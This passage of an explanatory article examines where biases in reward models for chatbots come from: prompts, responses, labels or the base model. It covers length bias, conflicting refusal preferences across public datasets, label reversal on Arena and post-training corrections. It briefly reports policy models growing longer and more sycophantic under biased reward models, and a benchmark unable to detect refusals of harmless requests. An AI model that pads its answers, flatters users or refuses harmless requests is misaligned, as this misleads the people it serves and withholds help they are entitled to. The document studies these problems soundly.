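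The gap in quality must also be the same size whichever response is longer. Without this assumption, the figures are consistent with length having no effect, if the better response is better by 1.39 when it is longer and by only 0.30 when it is shorter. This is plausible, since a long answer may be better because it contains everything the user needs, while a short one may be better only because it is tidier. A few dozen rewritten pairs that differ only in length would distinguish the two explanations.

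Nothing else that labellers like may accompany length, either. If the longer responses also have more headings, the 0.54 includes the effect of headings.

New labels can test the estimate. If new labellers who know to ignore padding choose the longer response about 54% of the time, the estimate was right. If they still choose it 65% of the time, either they share the bias or one of the assumptions is false.

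The prompts can also contribute to the bias, and the developer can often estimate how much by reweighting them. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 prompts ask for explanations, where the longer response wins 70% of the time, and 200 ask for summaries, where it wins 45% of the time, which gives the same 650 wins in total. If the chatbot's users ask for explanations and summaries equally often, the longer response should win 57.5% of the time, so half of the 15 points come from the mix of prompts. This divides the same 15 points differently, so the developer can't add it to the split between responses and labels. To separate the effects of prompts, responses and labels, the developer would have to repeat the expert's comparison within each type of prompt.

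### Searching for features that nobody suspected

All of this presupposes that the developer already suspects length. Movva and colleagues designed their automated method, mentioned earlier, to find features without a list of suspects. It has five steps:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI converts each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting response B's numbers from response A's leaves a description of how the two differ.
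2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, trains on these differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes in a few words what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different samples.
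4. A smaller model reads 300 other pairs and decides which response fits each description better. The correlation between its decisions and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if even that correlation could be due to chance.
5. A logistic regression estimates how each feature is related to the labels, with the difference in word count as a control:

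Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

The first four steps never use the labels, so they find the measurable preferences, and the regression then finds the expressed ones.

Long responses tend to have more headings, examples and caveats, so without the control for length, each of these would appear to help a response just because length does. But length is the only control, so a feature can still appear to help because of some other quality that accompanies it.

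To find out how much the features miss, Movva and colleagues used them to predict the labels and compared the results with those of a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the full text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features averaged 0.672 over five datasets and the reward model averaged 0.766. The gap was small on Chatbot Arena (0.700 against 0.716) but large on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789). If this method finds nothing alarming in a dataset like HH-RLHF, that is therefore weak evidence that the dataset has no alarming bias.

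Some evidence suggests that the features resemble people's own reasons. Community Alignment includes written explanations, which the method never used. A language model judged that 60% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% when the features were picked at random from the inactive ones.

Movva and colleagues warn that the features may correlate with people's choices without causing them. A large β is therefore only a reason to read the pairs and, if the feature matters, to test pairs that differ in that feature alone.

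The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so the published results don't cover factual accuracy in those fields. The method's features describe only the responses, because including the prompt didn't improve predictions. If annotators prefer long explanations but short summaries, the two preferences could therefore cancel out in the regression. Running it separately for each type of prompt would reveal them.

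### What the search found in public datasets

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed labellers to start conversations about values, but the candidate responses vary in different ways in the two datasets. In PRISM, they differ mainly in style, tone and whether they refuse. On abortion or religion, one response gives information and the other declines to answer. In Community Alignment, the responses mostly engage with the question but differ in content. For example, one may suggest practical steps and the other a change of mindset, or one may suggest luxury and the other a tight budget.

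Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the responses were made. PRISM's came from 21 models sampled independently, and Community Alignment's came from one model asked for responses with diverse values. This explanation is likely but not proved, because the two datasets also have different prompts. Whatever the cause, a developer who wants to know when people accept a refusal will learn very little from Community Alignment, regardless of what its labellers think about refusals.

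Labels in different datasets can also conflict. The researchers had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised the chance on Arena but lowered it in PRISM more than any other feature did.

The datasets conflict most over refusals. In Arena, refusing the user's request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. In HH-RLHF, however, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request lowered it by 34. Developers often combine such datasets, which trains the reward model on contradictory preferences about the same behaviour.

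Arena and HH-RLHF differ in their prompts, responses and labellers, so comparing them doesn't show that Arena's labellers are the source of the bias. Arena's visitors wanted their own requests fulfilled, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were paid to provoke a model and then judge its responses. The refusals also came from models built years apart. A simple test of the labellers' effect would have crowdworkers with written instructions about harm judge a few hundred of Arena's pairs, and some of Arena's visitors judge the same pairs again as a control.

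Differences between people within a single dataset are easier to interpret. In Community Alignment, responses written in paragraphs rather than lists were 48 points less likely to win, but the researchers estimate that 18% of labellers preferred paragraphs. This preference varied more from person to person than any other. The aversion to irrelevant talk of sustainability also varied with labellers' country and politics. Hiring different labellers would change effects that depend this much on the individual, even if the prompts and responses stayed the same.

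### Reversing 1,000 of Arena's labels

Movva and colleagues then tested a repair on the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, one response typically refused a request and the other produced unsafe content, and voters had nearly always chosen the unsafe one. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the modified dataset.

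On the safety questions in REWARDBENCH 2, a reward model has to pick the right response out of four. The model trained on the original labels was right on 8.9% of them, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to score compliance higher. With 1,000 labels reversed, it was right on 46.2%. Its results on the benchmark's other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

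This is strong evidence that a small, identifiable group of labels caused much of the problem. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because each of Malik and colleagues' safety questions has one response that declines and three that comply, and declining is always right. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%, so the test can't show whether the repaired model also rewards refusing harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. A developer who tries this repair should add prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, with a helpful answer as the right choice.

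Reversing labels also raises the question of who decides that they are wrong. The voters asked for something and deliberately chose the model that provided it. Some of what they asked for is content that few companies would want their chatbot to write. But one of the researchers' examples of an unsafe choice is a mock interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she has eaten the other passengers. This is dark comedy of a kind sold in bookshops, and a developer could reasonably side with the voter.

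A reversed label records the developer's policy instead of a person's preference. That can be legitimate, since a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes, but the dataset should show the change, for example by keeping the original label in one column and the policy label in another, along with the policy version. People who didn't design the filter should read a random sample of the affected pairs before anyone reverses the labels. Reversing a label makes sense if the policy clearly forbids the chosen response. If the readers disagree, dropping the pair is safer, and if the policy allows the response, the original label should stand.

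The choice affects model rankings as well as training. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ranking with the 1,000 labels reversed, the Elo ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Ruling out the language model underneath

A bias in the reward model's scores can come from the language model developers started with rather than from the dataset, because some of that language model's existing tendencies remain after training.

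The easiest check is to compare the reward model's scores with the labels on the same held-out pairs. If labellers chose the response with more jargon 54% of the time and the reward model gives it the higher score 75% of the time, the labels alone don't explain how strongly the model favours jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

A bias can also come from both the dataset and the starting model, as with the bias of reward models towards text from their own base model, described earlier. Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes responses by Tulu, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did, so part of the bias comes from the data. The rest comes from the starting model, since it remained when the researchers compared only reward models with the same training data.

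Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a similar effect for values. They had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had given its top scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers tested ten leading reward models on 27 positive prompts of this kind. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed on 27 negative prompts, such as those asking for "the worst thing ever". The underlying language models had the same tendencies before any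 reward training.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then persisted. With another collection, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. These results concern one-word answers, and a difference in how models score "Freedom" may matter little when they score a page of advice. Still, 100,000 pairs is more than many developers can afford to collect.

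A developer can run the same test by training reward models from two unrelated language models on one dataset. If only one reward model has the bias, its starting model is at least partly responsible, and relabelling the data would waste money. If both have it, the data is the more likely source, though two language models trained on much the same web pages can share a bias.

### An audit of five open datasets

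*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a large audit, shows how hard it is to judge labels without consulting people again. It examined five open datasets that developers use for DPO: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. A language model classified every prompt by task, difficulty and quality. A separate reward model, FsfairX, scored both responses in each pair.

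In the first four datasets, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues describe the other 20% to 30% as potentially misaligned. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to recognise than a slightly worse explanation.

When a reward model disagrees with a label, either could be wrong, and FsfairX is itself biased toward longer responses. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested it on RewardBench, where the right answers are known. It was correct in 95.1% of pairs when the better response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. At those rates, if a dataset's labels were all correct and the longer response was better in 60% of pairs, FsfairX would still disagree with 12% of the labels. Real pairs are often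 closer in quality than RewardBench's, so it would probably disagree with more. Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, but both models could be biased toward longer responses.

Filtering by such a model can add the bias to the data. If the developer in this example kept only the pairs on which FsfairX agreed with the label, the share won by the longer response would rise from 60% to 65%, even though every original label was correct. The filter would mostly remove pairs in which the shorter response was better, which teach a reward model not to rely on length.

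In the audit by Djuhera and colleagues, requests for information made up 37% to 51% of the prompts in the four general datasets, while editing, role-playing, brainstorming and planning each made up 2% to 6%. In HelpSteer, 35% of the prompts were of average quality or worse, often because they lacked context. Djuhera and colleagues also found that chosen responses to well-written prompts got higher scores, and they take this as evidence that poor prompts weaken training. That inference is less certain than the other findings because it compares scores across prompts, and training on pairs doesn't give scores the same zero point for every prompt.

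The researchers used their annotations to build a new mixture, UltraMix. Its first version kept only good prompts for which FsfairX's scores matched the label. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks for two models after DPO.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, the best original dataset | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000 pairs) | 54.16 | 60.48 |
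| With 17,000 more pairs, mostly on mathematics and code | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With 3,000 more requests for information and reasoning | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The first version barely beat TuluDPO with Llama and did worse on coding and following instructions with both models. The researchers traced this to the mix of tasks in the prompts, which their filter on quality and labels had changed by removing many requests for information and reasoning. They then relaxed the standard for prompts and added some of those requests back.

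The final mixture, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave the best average benchmark score for all eight models tested. But the researchers adjusted the recipe after seeing the benchmark results, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tests. The scores also don't show whether UltraMix reduced any particular bias, since none of the benchmarks measures a preference for length or agreement with the user.

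Counting prompt types, response lengths and formats before and after filtering can show whether the filter changed the mix of data. If a filter for bad labels removes twice as many summaries as explanations, it needs a separate threshold for each.

### Repairing the stage or correcting the scores

Once the tests point to a stage, the developer can usually choose a repair that leaves the others alone.

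| Source of the bias | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The bias changes when the developer reweights prompt types | Keep the new weights, or collect the types that are scarce |
| Responses | New responses to the same prompts reduce it | Add pairs in which the feature and quality conflict |
| Labels | Other people choose differently on the same pairs | Relabel the affected pairs under clearer instructions, or hire other labellers |
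| Starting language model | Reward models trained on the same data differ | Start from another model, or collect more pairs on the affected subject |

Faulty labels also have a repair that needs no new data. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, changed the training loss to allow for reversed labels. They model a label in two steps, in which a person first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model and then something may reverse it. With P for the probability of the intended choice and ε for the chance of a reversal, this gives:

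probability of the recorded choice = (1 − ε) × P + ε × (1 − P)

The method lets the chance of a reversed label vary from pair to pair and estimates it from features related to how hard the judgement was. It is suited to misclicks and hasty choices, but it wouldn't have corrected Arena's votes on refusals, because those voters voted as they intended.

Developers can also leave the dataset alone and correct the reward model after training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only the final layer, a list of weights w that turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. For each of several known features, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, they find the direction C in which the representation changes as the feature increases. They then subtract part of the weights along that direction:

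new w = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

With λ = 1, the score no longer changes along C. For each feature, the method sets λ to the value that makes the largest change without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs too much. For a new dataset, it uses the responses and their scores, but no labels, to choose which edits to apply.

Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on a difficult version of RM-Bench, from 67.0% to 73.9% on a benchmark of judging biases, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena pairs in which style and people's choices conflict. These gains were larger than those from two methods that retrained the reward model. The gain was largest on the Arena pairs, where the edits stopped style from misleading the reward models but left them about as accurate as random guessing at picking the response people preferred.

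The benefits carried over to policies trained with the edited reward model. When a small Qwen model was trained with the unedited reward model, its average answer length rose from 274 to 331 words. With the edited reward model, its answers averaged 285 words, and an AI judge rated them slightly better. For a small Llama model, the edit made answers shorter and less sycophantic with no change in quality.

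Shinoda and colleagues intervene deeper in the network. They find neurons whose activity follows one of five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and fix each of these neurons (less than 2% of the total) at its median value while the reward model is scoring. They compare this with a much simpler correction that subtracts 0.001 points for every character in the response. The table gives the results for FsfairX. The last two columns show the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo of a Llama model trained with DPO on FsfairX's choices.

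| Correction | Accuracy, better response longer | Accuracy, better response shorter | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Fixed neurons | 95.3% | 78.0% | 51.2% | 39.5% |

Fixing the neurons did no harm here but hardly reduced the length bias. The crude penalty removed slightly more than half of the gap between the two kinds of pair, but lowered accuracy somewhat where the longer response was better. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, fixing the neurons raised one reward model's score by two points and slightly lowered FsfairX's.

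Corrections after training are the only option for someone who has downloaded a reward model without its data, and they are a sensible stopgap while a developer collects new labels. But they can't supply information that the dataset never contained. In the earlier example where length always tracked quality, the reward model learned weights of 1 for quality and 1 for length, when the right weights were 2 and 0. A perfect length penalty would change the weights to 1 and 0. The model would then rank every pair correctly but give quality only half the weight that people do. Adding pairs in which the better response is shorter would recover both weights. The developer would need some of those pairs anyway to set the size of the penalty.
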